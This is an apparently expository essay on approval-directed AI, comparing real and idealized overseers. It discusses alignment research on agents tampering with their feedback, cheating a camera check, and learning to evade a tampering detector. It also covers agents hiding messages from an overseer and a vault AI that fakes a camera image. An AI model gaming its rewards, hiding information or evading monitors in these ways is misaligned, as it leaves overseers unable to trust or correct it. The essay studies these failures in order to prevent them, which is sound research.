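Arthur could get undeserved approval by interfering with the real Hugh, such as by flattering him, drugging him or altering the record of his ratings. He could also leave Hugh alone and choose a plan that the prediction of Hugh overrates. Turner's objection concerns only the second method. He noted that the evaluator doesn't have to exist, because an agent could choose plans by predicting how highly Albert Einstein would rate them and still search out the flaws in that prediction.

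The model may predict that Hugh would approve a bad plan when he would actually reject it. It may also predict correctly that Hugh would approve a bad plan, as with the maintenance schedule that ruins the factory. Asking the real Hugh before acting catches the model's mistake but not his own.

The best experiments on approval are mostly about agents that interfere with their feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests one way to stop this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, receives a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

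To see why this helps, suppose that working deserves a rating of 5 and tampering with the display deserves 1, but tampering adds 10 to the next number displayed. An agent that receives a rating for what it has just done sees 5 for working and 11 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose that the agent instead asks about an action chosen separately from the one it takes, and that it tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of the answers, whichever action the question was about. Working gets an average of 10 and tampering an average of 6. The difference is 4, the same as between the ratings they deserve, so the agent learns to work.

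Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results here are for the version trained with policy gradients, a standard method that makes well-rated actions more likely.

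| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The two ordinary agents and the agent with true rewards used a different learning algorithm, so small differences between the returns may not mean much. Taken at face value, the return was about 7% lower with decoupled approval than with true rewards. In a second version, based on Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12% and raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9.

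The agent that received approval for its own actions tampered when a block was on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek blocks out. Because each action was judged on its own, the agent had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Rejecting whatever looks bad can fail. The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

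The proof behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, so it fails if an action can raise its own rating more than the others. The proof also assumes that the approval is accurate before any tampering. In the experiment, the approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so the apple collector's overseer knew the task very well. A real Hugh would also have to judge actions that nobody carries out, without seeing what they would have led to.

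Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar test on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can push in both and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from results the DeepMind team released. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the job properly in 7.7%, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9%.

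The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the job correctly. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which the agent performed well without cheating.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that a step was proper behavior, another estimated the chance that it was cheating, and the rating was the difference between the two. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran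 most settings only once. Whoever labeled the examples could tell cheating from honest work, so the classifiers imitate an overseer who makes errors but knows what cheating looks like.

The loan and programming tasks are closer to the case of an overseer who can't judge the agent's work, because the overseer misses the cheating. MONA prevented it anyway, which is good evidence that an agent can avoid some schemes that nobody would have detected. But these schemes needed at least two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about a single action that looks better than it is, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. According to their analysis, the agent also still has an incentive to make the rater think its present action will turn out well. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but they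 don't know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman agent.

None of these tasks contained a good plan that the overseer would have rejected because he couldn't understand it. In the apple and camera tasks, the approval came from something that could already do the task well, and in the loan task the best honest decision was an ordinary one. The experiments therefore don't show how much an agent loses by staying within its overseer's understanding. To measure that, researchers would need a task where they know of a better plan that the overseer can't recognize as better. They would then have to count how often the agent passes up that plan and how often it picks one that only looks better.

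## What is an idealized overseer, and what difficulties come with one?

For Arthur to act on the ratings of an idealized overseer, somebody has to describe how to get from the real Hugh to a hypothetical Hugh who knows far more and has far longer to think. Philosophers and AI researchers have written several such descriptions, but they did so to define what is good for a person or what a powerful AI should aim at, not to rate single actions. It therefore isn't obvious how many of the problems with those descriptions apply to Arthur.

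### Four ways to idealize a person

The oldest descriptions of an idealized overseer come from ethics, where philosophers ask what makes something good for someone. A common answer is that a person's good is what they would want if they foresaw all the consequences. This excludes mistaken desires, such as wanting to drink from a glass of bleach that looks like water. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013), who compared these theories with proposals for AI, trace this answer to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. But someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, while a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to, because they would already know. In 1986 Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want the actual person to want. His procedure gives a person full and vivid information about their situation, removes their errors of reasoning, and produces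 advice for the actual person. Connie Rosati later called such accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in the company of others. For example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and a helper who knows this would say that Fred really wants box B. The AI would use a model of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of their brain, along with whatever else it knows, and act where the results for everyone agree strongly enough. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later made the conditions stricter, so that people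 would know everything the AI knew and could consider all the arguments as fast as it could. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the output of the procedure as new code that overwrites the AI.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a procedure mathematically precise. The discussion under his announcement of it, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, explains that H is a mathematical description of one person's brain and T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The definition puts H in a hypothetical environment with T, where the person works for as long as they like and then gives a single number, U, which the AI tries to maximize. The person can use T to create company, study philosophy, and simulate worlds like ours to see what the AI does in them, so U can depend on how the AI behaves. The AI only has to reason about what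 U would be, without running the process, much as we can be fairly sure that the person would not reward torture. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

Bostrom's chapter on the subject in *Superintelligence* compares several procedures, including Yudkowsky's and an instruction to do whatever is morally right. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes an example of Bostrom's that shows what they have in common. An AI's goal is to realize whatever values Bostrom has written down in a sealed envelope. It uses evidence about what he might have written to assign probabilities, perhaps 3% to one set of values and 17% to another, and acts on the weighted average. New evidence changes the AI's beliefs about what he wrote, but its goal stays the same. In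 indirect normativity, the envelope contains whatever the idealized person would say.

Arthur takes a description of Hugh, the conditions under which Hugh reflects, and a proposed action, and outputs a rating. He doesn't need a complete statement of what Hugh values, so he might avoid some of the difficulties.

### Picking out the person

Christiano's definition of H starts from recordings of a brain and searches for a model that explains them. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already identified a problem with such definitions. They usually select the simplest model, meaning the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. If the universe follows short laws, that program may describe the whole universe and then specify where Hugh is in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing Hugh's brain on its own takes 10<sup>15</sup> bits, while describing the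 universe takes a million bits and locating Hugh in it takes another thousand. The second description is far shorter and reproduces the recordings perfectly, but it contains no separate model of Hugh that the designer could extract and give access to an unlimited computer.

An approval-directed agent, Arthur, doesn't need a definition of an ordinary overseer, Hugh, because Hugh exists and a model can learn from his ratings of actions. Christiano wrote in 2014 that a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably fail harmlessly, because it is unlikely to pick out some other intelligent being by accident. But if the overseer is an idealized Hugh who has thought for a thousand years, there are no ratings from him to learn from. To predict one, Arthur has to extrapolate from the real Hugh's ratings with the help of a definition of the idealized Hugh.

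Even a correct definition may be of little use to an AI. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined replacing the definition's brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The definition would still identify the same person, and we would still know that this person hates torture, but an AI that couldn't reverse the hash could not work that out from the definition. The reply was that the AI could notice how well people predict each other, then borrow their models or ask them. The commenter doubted that the AI would know what to ask before it had a usable model of a person.

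Others in the discussion worried about what the AI would do before it knew its goal. It could still expect computers and energy to be useful, so it might seize them to find out what its goal was, however much that harmed people. Arthur is less likely to do this, because seizing computers would need a high rating like any other action, and even a crude model of the real Hugh would predict a low one.

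### Saying what reflection is

To define reflection precisely, the designer has to make a surprising number of choices. For example, if the person in Christiano's formalization accidentally starts a calculation that never ends, the process never outputs a number. The designer could have the computer stop every calculation after, say, a million years. But Christiano eventually wanted the person to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit.

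The person's surroundings matter too. One commenter compared the proposal to kidnapping someone and locking them in a box for life to answer a moral question. The prisoner might fall mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could use the computer to build very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. That solution leaves still more decisions to the person inside. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the whole formalization delegates in this way, describing how to hand the job to simulated people but not how they should do it. Christiano had intended to delegate, since he thought the philosophical work was better left to somebody with more time, while people in the real world concentrated on avoiding catastrophe.

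Someone still has to decide which conditions make the person's answer trustworthy. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers three ways to decide and finds problems with each. The facts alone aren't enough, because even complete information leaves open how Hugh should weigh his conflicting intuitions. If Hugh's present views determine the conditions, he can't be wrong about how to reflect, and he may not have a consistent view. If his idealized views determine them, the definition is circular, like choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Hugh's later endorsement of the process would prove little, since a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would endorse the brainwashing. Carlsmith also can't find a natural point at which to stop idealizing. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say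 why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion.

Yudkowsky tried to build an answer into his procedure. Under his formula, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they wish it to, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if they would want that. Someone still has to write the first version, and the later ones depend on it.

Christiano's few hours at a desk are much easier to define than a thousand years of thought. His proposal is still vague, since it doesn't say what is on the desk or whom Hugh may telephone. But Hugh can spend an afternoon at his desk and see whether the telephone makes a difference. Nobody can run a similar test on a thousand years of thought, so the difficulty of defining the conditions remains in full for an idealized overseer.

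### The order of arguments

What people conclude can depend on the order in which they hear things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a study in which people described their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. They also cite a study in which researchers argued with participants about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some participants then contradicted their earlier judgment.

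The order in which Hugh hears arguments could change what Arthur does. Suppose Hugh rates both a new shift schedule and the alternative, insulating the pipes, at 5. One argument supports rating the schedule 9 and another supports rating it 1, and each moves Hugh halfway from his current rating to the one it supports. If he hears the favorable argument first, his rating goes from 5 to 7 and then down to 4, so Arthur insulates the pipes. If he hears it second, his rating goes from 5 to 3 and then up to 6, so Arthur changes the shifts. Repeating the arguments doesn't settle the rating. If Hugh keeps alternating between them, it ends up swinging between about 3.7 and 6.3, depending on which he heard last. With ten arguments, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

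Sobel raised a related objection to ideal-advisor theories in 1994. A person's informed views change over time, so each of us has many ideal advisors, who may disagree. Yudkowsky proposed measuring this disagreement, which he called "spread", and leaving options open where it is large. In the example, the average over the two orders is 5, which ties with the pipes and so doesn't help Arthur choose. Muehlhauser and crazy88 instead suggest a parliament, adapted from Bostrom, in which versions of the person who have developed along different paths vote and trade with each other. A commenter on their article thought the number of voices should be limited only by how many a computer can model. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that someone has to choose the members. If most of the possible paths drive a person insane, choosing at random produces a mostly insane parliament.

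Most paths may lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith thinks there could be a good deal of agreement even without full convergence, since probably few of a person's idealized versions would want to maximize the amount of helium. That much agreement would be enough to rule out absurd plans, but not to choose between the shifts and the pipes.

Shorter reflection doesn't remove this difficulty, because a survey can produce order effects within minutes. Arthur also gets a new rating at every step, so if the order of the arguments varies between ratings, he may start changing the shifts and then abandon the change halfway. But a real overseer can reconsider later, unlike a system that extrapolates people's wishes once and then acts on the result permanently.

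### Motives that change along the way

Reflection is meant to change some of a person's motives. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow hatred entirely. If he did, the memory of his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants.

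It's harder to say which changes don't count. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns of this effect may consider the book brainwashing, but would consider it insightful after reading it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows the person to hear more arguments "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". To apply this condition, the designer must already know which arguments would hack the person's brain.

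Being in a hypothetical environment could change the overseer in other ways. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano remarked that anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. One commenter expected the person to create an attractive companion first and eventually put off the work indefinitely. Another pointed out that a partly selfish person might direct the AI to serve their simulated self instead of the real one.

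All of these difficulties grow the longer Hugh reflects. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that his priorities would change in a way he would now reject, the chance of such a change would be about 1 in 6,000 over four hours, 31% over a year and 97% over ten years. The daily rate is invented, and it might fall as Hugh's views settle, but the example shows why Christiano considers hours of reflection safer to specify than ages of it. Short periods are easier to predict and leave less time for unexpected lines of thought. Limiting reflection to hours is a good answer to drift, but it gives up most of the reflection that made the idealized overseer attractive.

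Drift is especially dangerous if the overseer knows what his ratings are for. Christiano pointed out in 2014 that if Hugh specifies the wrong overseer by mistake, that overseer has a reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh. Otherwise Hugh would notice and correct the mistake, and the overseer would lose his influence over the world. Christiano thought this was unlikely to matter, again because a failed specification of Hugh would probably not describe an intelligent being. That reason doesn't apply to drift, where the designer has specified Hugh correctly but Hugh becomes someone else during the thousand years.

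### Why listen to the better-informed Hugh?

Even if reflection goes well, it isn't clear that Arthur should side with the idealized Hugh when he disagrees with the real one. Besides the problem of too many advisers, Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed person may judge an ordinary life badly. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize it, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who stayed sane might see an ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person was better off dead.

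A parliament avoids the amnesia because no member has to live every life. But its members have to judge lives they haven't lived, and they may still look down on ordinary ones.

Hugh might need to live other people's lives to rate a plan that would change what the factory's workers want from their lives, but not to rate the insulation of some pipes, so Arthur faces this part of the difficulty only for some actions. Christiano also offers the reassurance that even a crude model of Hugh would predict that he would disapprove of being killed. Sobel's adviser weakens that reassurance, because the prediction is less certain for a Hugh who has spent centuries as something much greater than a human being.

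The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. Some philosophers hold that things are good for a person because the person desires them, and Enoch asked why they should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's argument in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, improving someone's desires seems to make sense only if there is an independent right answer for the desires to match, which these philosophers deny. Sobel replied that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. For example, a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream has them clean their palate between flavors, though nobody supposes that the best flavor is independent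 of what the taster likes. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Arthur's designer can often avoid this dispute. If Hugh's informed rating of a new catalyst is only evidence of how well the catalyst will work, then giving him more information is just a way to make the rating more accurate. Muehlhauser and crazy88 make a similar point about Yudkowsky's proposal. It is a method for finding out what people value, so it can be useful without being exactly right, whereas an ideal-advisor theory defines value and has to be plausible in every case. The dispute still matters for plans whose worth may be no more than what Hugh would say about them after enough thought.

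As an extreme example of such a plan, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. This version says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead, but can't explain why in terms a human would understand. It may have seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which. He thinks people can decide how far to trust their hypothetical selves, but can't leave that decision to those selves.

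Yudkowsky recognized the problem and used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an idealized wish to the person who supposedly has it. He thought a human helper should stop when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too unreliable and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He would let an AI go further, but he wanted it to be more cautious about an idealized "yes" than about an idealized "no". For example, if there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't comprehend, the AI has good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

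A designer could use the same idea with Arthur by giving the idealized Hugh only a veto over actions. In the factory, he would veto the maintenance schedule that hides the corrosion. Arthur would then insulate the pipes, because the real Hugh still underrates the catalyst. The veto leaves the real Hugh with most of the authority, but it doesn't make Arthur competitive. The designer would also have to exempt shutdown from the veto, or an idealized Hugh who wanted Arthur to keep running could overrule the real one.

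### Inferring values from mistaken behavior

A procedure that corrects Fred's mistakes has to know which of his choices were mistakes. When Fred asks for box A, the helper concludes that he wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of watching Fred can justify this conclusion without further assumptions.

They split a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, called the policy π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

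p(R) = π

The difficulty is that any reward function R can fit the observed behavior. For every R, there is a planner that produces that behavior, even if it is only the planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

Suppose Hugh drinks coffee instead of tea in the morning and smokes a cigarette in the evening. Tea and not smoking each have a value of 0. The first three explanations below are the kinds Armstrong and Mindermann construct, and the fourth is the one most people who know Hugh would give.

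| Explanation | Value of coffee | Value of smoking | How Hugh chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 1 | Takes what he values most | Bring coffee and cigarettes |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 | −1 | Takes what he values least | Take both away |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |
| Addicted | 1 | −1 | Takes what he values most, except when he smokes | Bring coffee and help him quit |

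All four explanations predict the same behavior. More observation can't show which one is right, because in the proof the observer already knows what Hugh would do in every situation. If Hugh says he wants to quit, that is also behavior, and each explanation can account for it. A helper who picks the wrong explanation can do as much harm as possible, and one who tosses a coin to decide about the cigarettes still suffers half the worst possible loss on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible when the reward function could be anything.

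Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well, but that doesn't work here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Hugh's behavior, and the first three need hardly anything else. The fourth also has to record which of his choices are mistakes. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish Hugh's values from their exact opposite, because reversing the signs of both the values and the planner adds almost no length.

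The argument about simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. It also relies on the conjecture that believable explanations are long, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of human bias. People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let an AI work out what people want.

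Arthur doesn't need any of this to predict elicited approval. Hugh's ratings are behavior, and all four explanations predict the same rating for a delivery of cigarettes, so Arthur doesn't have to choose among them. What Hugh would say after considering the facts for a few hours is also behavior, even if he never does so. Christiano's 2012 formalization avoids the theorem in the same way, because it depends on what a brain would eventually output and doesn't separate the brain's values from its errors.

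The difficulty appears when the designer defines the overseer by removing errors, as Railton did. Without their errors, the four Hughs no longer agree. The rational one approves of the cigarettes, the addicted one rejects them, and the perfectly irrational one rejects the coffee as well. Yudkowsky's procedure has the same problem if the AI corrects Fred's beliefs while keeping his desires fixed, because the AI must first distinguish his beliefs from his desires.

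A designer who only predicts what Hugh would say after reflecting has to accept any mistakes Hugh makes along the way. Acting on the prediction also requires the normative assumption that Hugh's final answer is right, even if he is wrong about other things. This assumption is much simpler than a complete theory of human error, but it is false for a smoker who spends an afternoon reflecting and talks himself into buying another pack.

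Most of these difficulties are smaller if Hugh reflects for a few hours than if he becomes an idealized overseer, so how many of them Arthur inherits depends on how much reflection Hugh needs to judge an action.

| Difficulty | Hugh reflects for a few hours | Idealized overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the person | Not at all, since the real Hugh supplies examples | In part, since no examples show his ratings after ages of thought |
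| Saying what reflection is | In part, but Hugh can test the conditions | In full |
| Order of arguments | In part, but Hugh can reconsider | In full |
| Changing motives | In part, with little time for drift | In full, and the overseer may hide the change |
| Authority over the real Hugh | In part, but Hugh can usually follow the reasons | In full, or in part if the overseer can only veto |
| Inferring values from behavior | Not at all | In full if the definition removes Hugh's errors, otherwise not at all |

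## Does judging an action need less idealization than judging an outcome?

The more Hugh has to learn before his ratings are good enough to act on, the more of these difficulties Arthur inherits. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that rating an action takes far less reflection than rating an outcome. To rate a whole future, Hugh might have to evaluate billions of years of history and worlds as alien to us as our world would be to the first farmers. He would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become a radically different and wiser person. But to rate an AI's action well enough to guide the AI, he needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

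If this is right, Hugh doesn't have to become an idealized overseer. Arthur's knowledge sets the standard, and Arthur is a real machine that people can question and inspect. Christiano thought this mattered mainly because developers could then do the reflection in the real world, with help from AI systems, and train Arthur on the resulting ratings.

### The diamond in the box

In Christiano's example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He argues that people only need to judge which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence, after thinking about it at least as much as the AI can. They don't need to reflect long enough to find out which box holds the diamond, even though they could.

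He gives no probabilities, so suppose Arthur's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in the left box. Hugh rates each box by the chance that it holds the diamond. The table compares a Hugh who knows only what Arthur knows with two who know more.

| What Hugh knows | His rating of the left box | Rating Arthur expects, left | Rating Arthur expects, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's evidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
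| Arthur's evidence, plus a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.90 if the test favors left (62% chance), otherwise 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Where the diamond is | 1 if it is on the left (70% chance), otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Arthur opens the left box in every case. It doesn't know what the better-informed Hughs would have learned, so it averages over the possibilities, and the average always equals its own estimate.

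This holds in general. Write u(a) for the worth of what action a leads to, A for Arthur's information and O for the overseer's. Hugh rates the action at E[ u(a) | O ], its expected worth given what he knows. Arthur can't see O, so it takes the action with the highest value of

E[ E[ u(a) | O ] | A ]

If O includes everything in A, the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory, gives

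E[ E[ u(a) | O ] | A ] = E[ u(a) | A ]

O doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so Arthur makes the same choice whether Hugh knows exactly what Arthur knows or the whole history of the universe.

An idealized overseer therefore doesn't protect against dangers that Arthur can't foresee. For example, if Arthur has no evidence that the maintenance schedule lets corrosion build up out of sight, it will expect even an all-knowing Hugh to approve of the schedule, and will go ahead with it.

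The right-hand side is also exactly what a goal-directed agent with the utility function u would maximize. Christiano's argument is therefore a reply to the claim that approval direction inherits the difficulties of defining an idealized person, but not to the claim that the two designs have the same target. If Hugh rates actions by all their consequences, the argument supports the second claim.

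### When Hugh lacks something Arthur knows

The result fails if Arthur knows something that Hugh doesn't. Suppose Arthur has noticed fresh scratches on the right box, which make it 90% likely that the diamond is there. Hugh hasn't seen them and still rates the left box 0.7. Arthur predicts this rating correctly and opens the left box, so he finds the diamond 10% of the time instead of the 90% he would get by opening the right box.

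Giving Hugh other information may not help. Suppose he has the test that is right 80% of the time, but still doesn't know about the scratches. Arthur expects the test to favor the right box with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In that case Hugh would rate the left box 0.37; otherwise he would rate it 0.90. The average rating is about 0.51, so Arthur still opens the left box, although Hugh would open the right box 74% of the time. Hugh knows a great deal that Arthur doesn't, but Arthur needs only his opinion about the scratches.

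Arthur can also do harm when Hugh lacks information. If Arthur knows about the corrosion and Hugh doesn't, Arthur still adopts the schedule because Hugh would approve of it.

### How much a collapse should count

The derivation also assumes that Hugh's ratings reflect how much is at stake. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, all-or-nothing ratings lead Arthur to drive across a bridge despite a 1% chance that it will collapse. Christiano gives no payoffs, so suppose that a safe crossing is worth 1, a collapse −1,000 and a detour 0. If Hugh rates each action by its worth, crossing has an expected rating of

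0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

and Arthur takes the detour. With these payoffs, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a collapse is below 1 in 1,001.

All-or-nothing ratings fail because Arthur believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. A Hugh who knew only what Arthur knows would see that a 1% risk is too high and would give his 1 to the detour. With graded ratings, Hugh can know more than Arthur, but he then has to decide how many safe crossings would make up for one collapse. This is a judgment about outcomes, though engineers routinely make such judgments about bridges.

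### A smarter overseer can still miss things

The law of iterated expectations describes reasoners who immediately see everything their information implies. Real reasoners have to find the implications, so A and O must include the arguments each has found as well as what each has observed. Christiano partly allows for this by requiring Hugh to think at least as long as the AI, but Hugh can do that without finding the same arguments.

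*Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, describes this problem for an overseer who is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in only part of its solution. The overseer wants to reward the part if it fits some full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part can be completed, although the agent knows that it can.

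The overseer's reward is good enough if it is an efficient estimate of the action's true worth from the agent's point of view. Roughly, the agent must be unable to predict the overseer's mistakes. If B(y) is the overseer's rating of action y and U(y) its true worth, this requires

E[ B(y) | A ] = E[ U(y) | A ]

for every action y the agent might take. An overseer who rates everything 2 points too high does no harm, because the order of the actions stays the same. An overseer who overrates only the plans with hidden corrosion does a lot, provided the agent can tell which plans those are. Oversight that passes this test is adequate for the agent in question, and may stop being adequate for a more capable one.

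In the Sudoku example, the agent could show the rest of its solution. In a harder example on the page, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but it can't detect the messages, so it has to give every picture the same score. A commenter pointed out that the agent can't fix this by explaining itself, because a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it's clean, and an agent that hid a message has no reason to offer that proof. The commenter added that in realistic settings there will be many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the agent to reveal the ones against its own proposal. Rewarding the agent for useful information might work, but if it also picks the action, it may choose actions that give it a lot to report.

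The overseer could instead look at the agent's thoughts. *Informed oversight* notes that this requires some understanding of how the agent's mind works. In 2014 Christiano suggested having Hugh rate not only a chess program's final move but also much smaller decisions, such as how it explores lines of play. Many hypothetical copies of Hugh could follow the agent's thinking and keep each other informed. Hugh could also approve a change to the agent's thinking only if somebody can explain it to him. These measures would reduce the chance that Arthur knows something Hugh doesn't, although the last one would rule out effective ways of thinking that nobody can explain.

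### What it means to know everything an AI knows

Christiano tried to define the standard more exactly in *Towards formalizing universality*. An AI's knowledge needn't take the form of statements. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano wants the overseer to do better than any set of beliefs that people could reasonably attribute to the program.

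The overseer can't be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some of a person's estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore asks whose estimates we would trust. Let E be our own expectations, E<sub>O</sub> the overseer's, and Φ any simple fact about what the overseer and the program believe. The overseer's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every quantity X,

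E[ X | Φ ] = E[ E<sub>O</sub>[X] | Φ ]

For example, if we learned that the overseer estimates a bridge's maximum load at 30 tons and the program estimates 20, we would expect the actual maximum to be about 30. This definition can replace "O includes A" in the derivation, and it also covers reasoners who don't see everything their information implies. It preserves the idea of "nothing more" because Christiano wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the program it dominates. Whether the overseer dominates the program depends on who is judging, since a company's engineers might trust the overseer over their AI on every question while a customer who knows something they don't would disagree.

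Programs that people find by trial and error are a hard case. Suppose a search finds a program that accurately predicts events in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. The simulation contains a lot of information about Alice and Bob, but only as positions of atoms. To match the program, the overseer has to find rules that connect the atoms to the people, perhaps by testing which rules explain other things he knows about them. He can't ignore the program, because its accurate predictions are a good reason to believe it. Christiano listed several ways to build an overseer that might meet the standard, but thought none plausibly would without further mechanisms.

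### Getting the AI's knowledge out

If developers train Arthur on real ratings, the reflection has to actually take place. Christiano expected this to limit the reflection to something like a week of people working with existing AI systems, and called it a big open question whether that would leave the person well enough informed. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he treated whether people could come to understand everything their AI systems "understand" as one of the key questions for controlling AI.

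*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned part of this into a more exact problem. In it, an AI runs the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. That sequence might stop the thief, or it might let the thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. This information is its latent knowledge, and the problem is to train the AI to report it.

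The vault example shows how modest Christiano's standard can be. Hugh can reject the plan without understanding the vault's machinery or how the theft works, as long as he can ask whether the diamond is still there and get the predictor's real answer.

The obvious method is to add a reporter to the AI and train it to answer questions in simple cases where people are sure of the truth. But two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, so they score the same in training, but they differ when a theft is too well hidden for people to notice, which is when Hugh needs the reporter. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator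 scores better because it copies their mistakes. A designer who ends up with a human simulator is back to relying on elicited approval.

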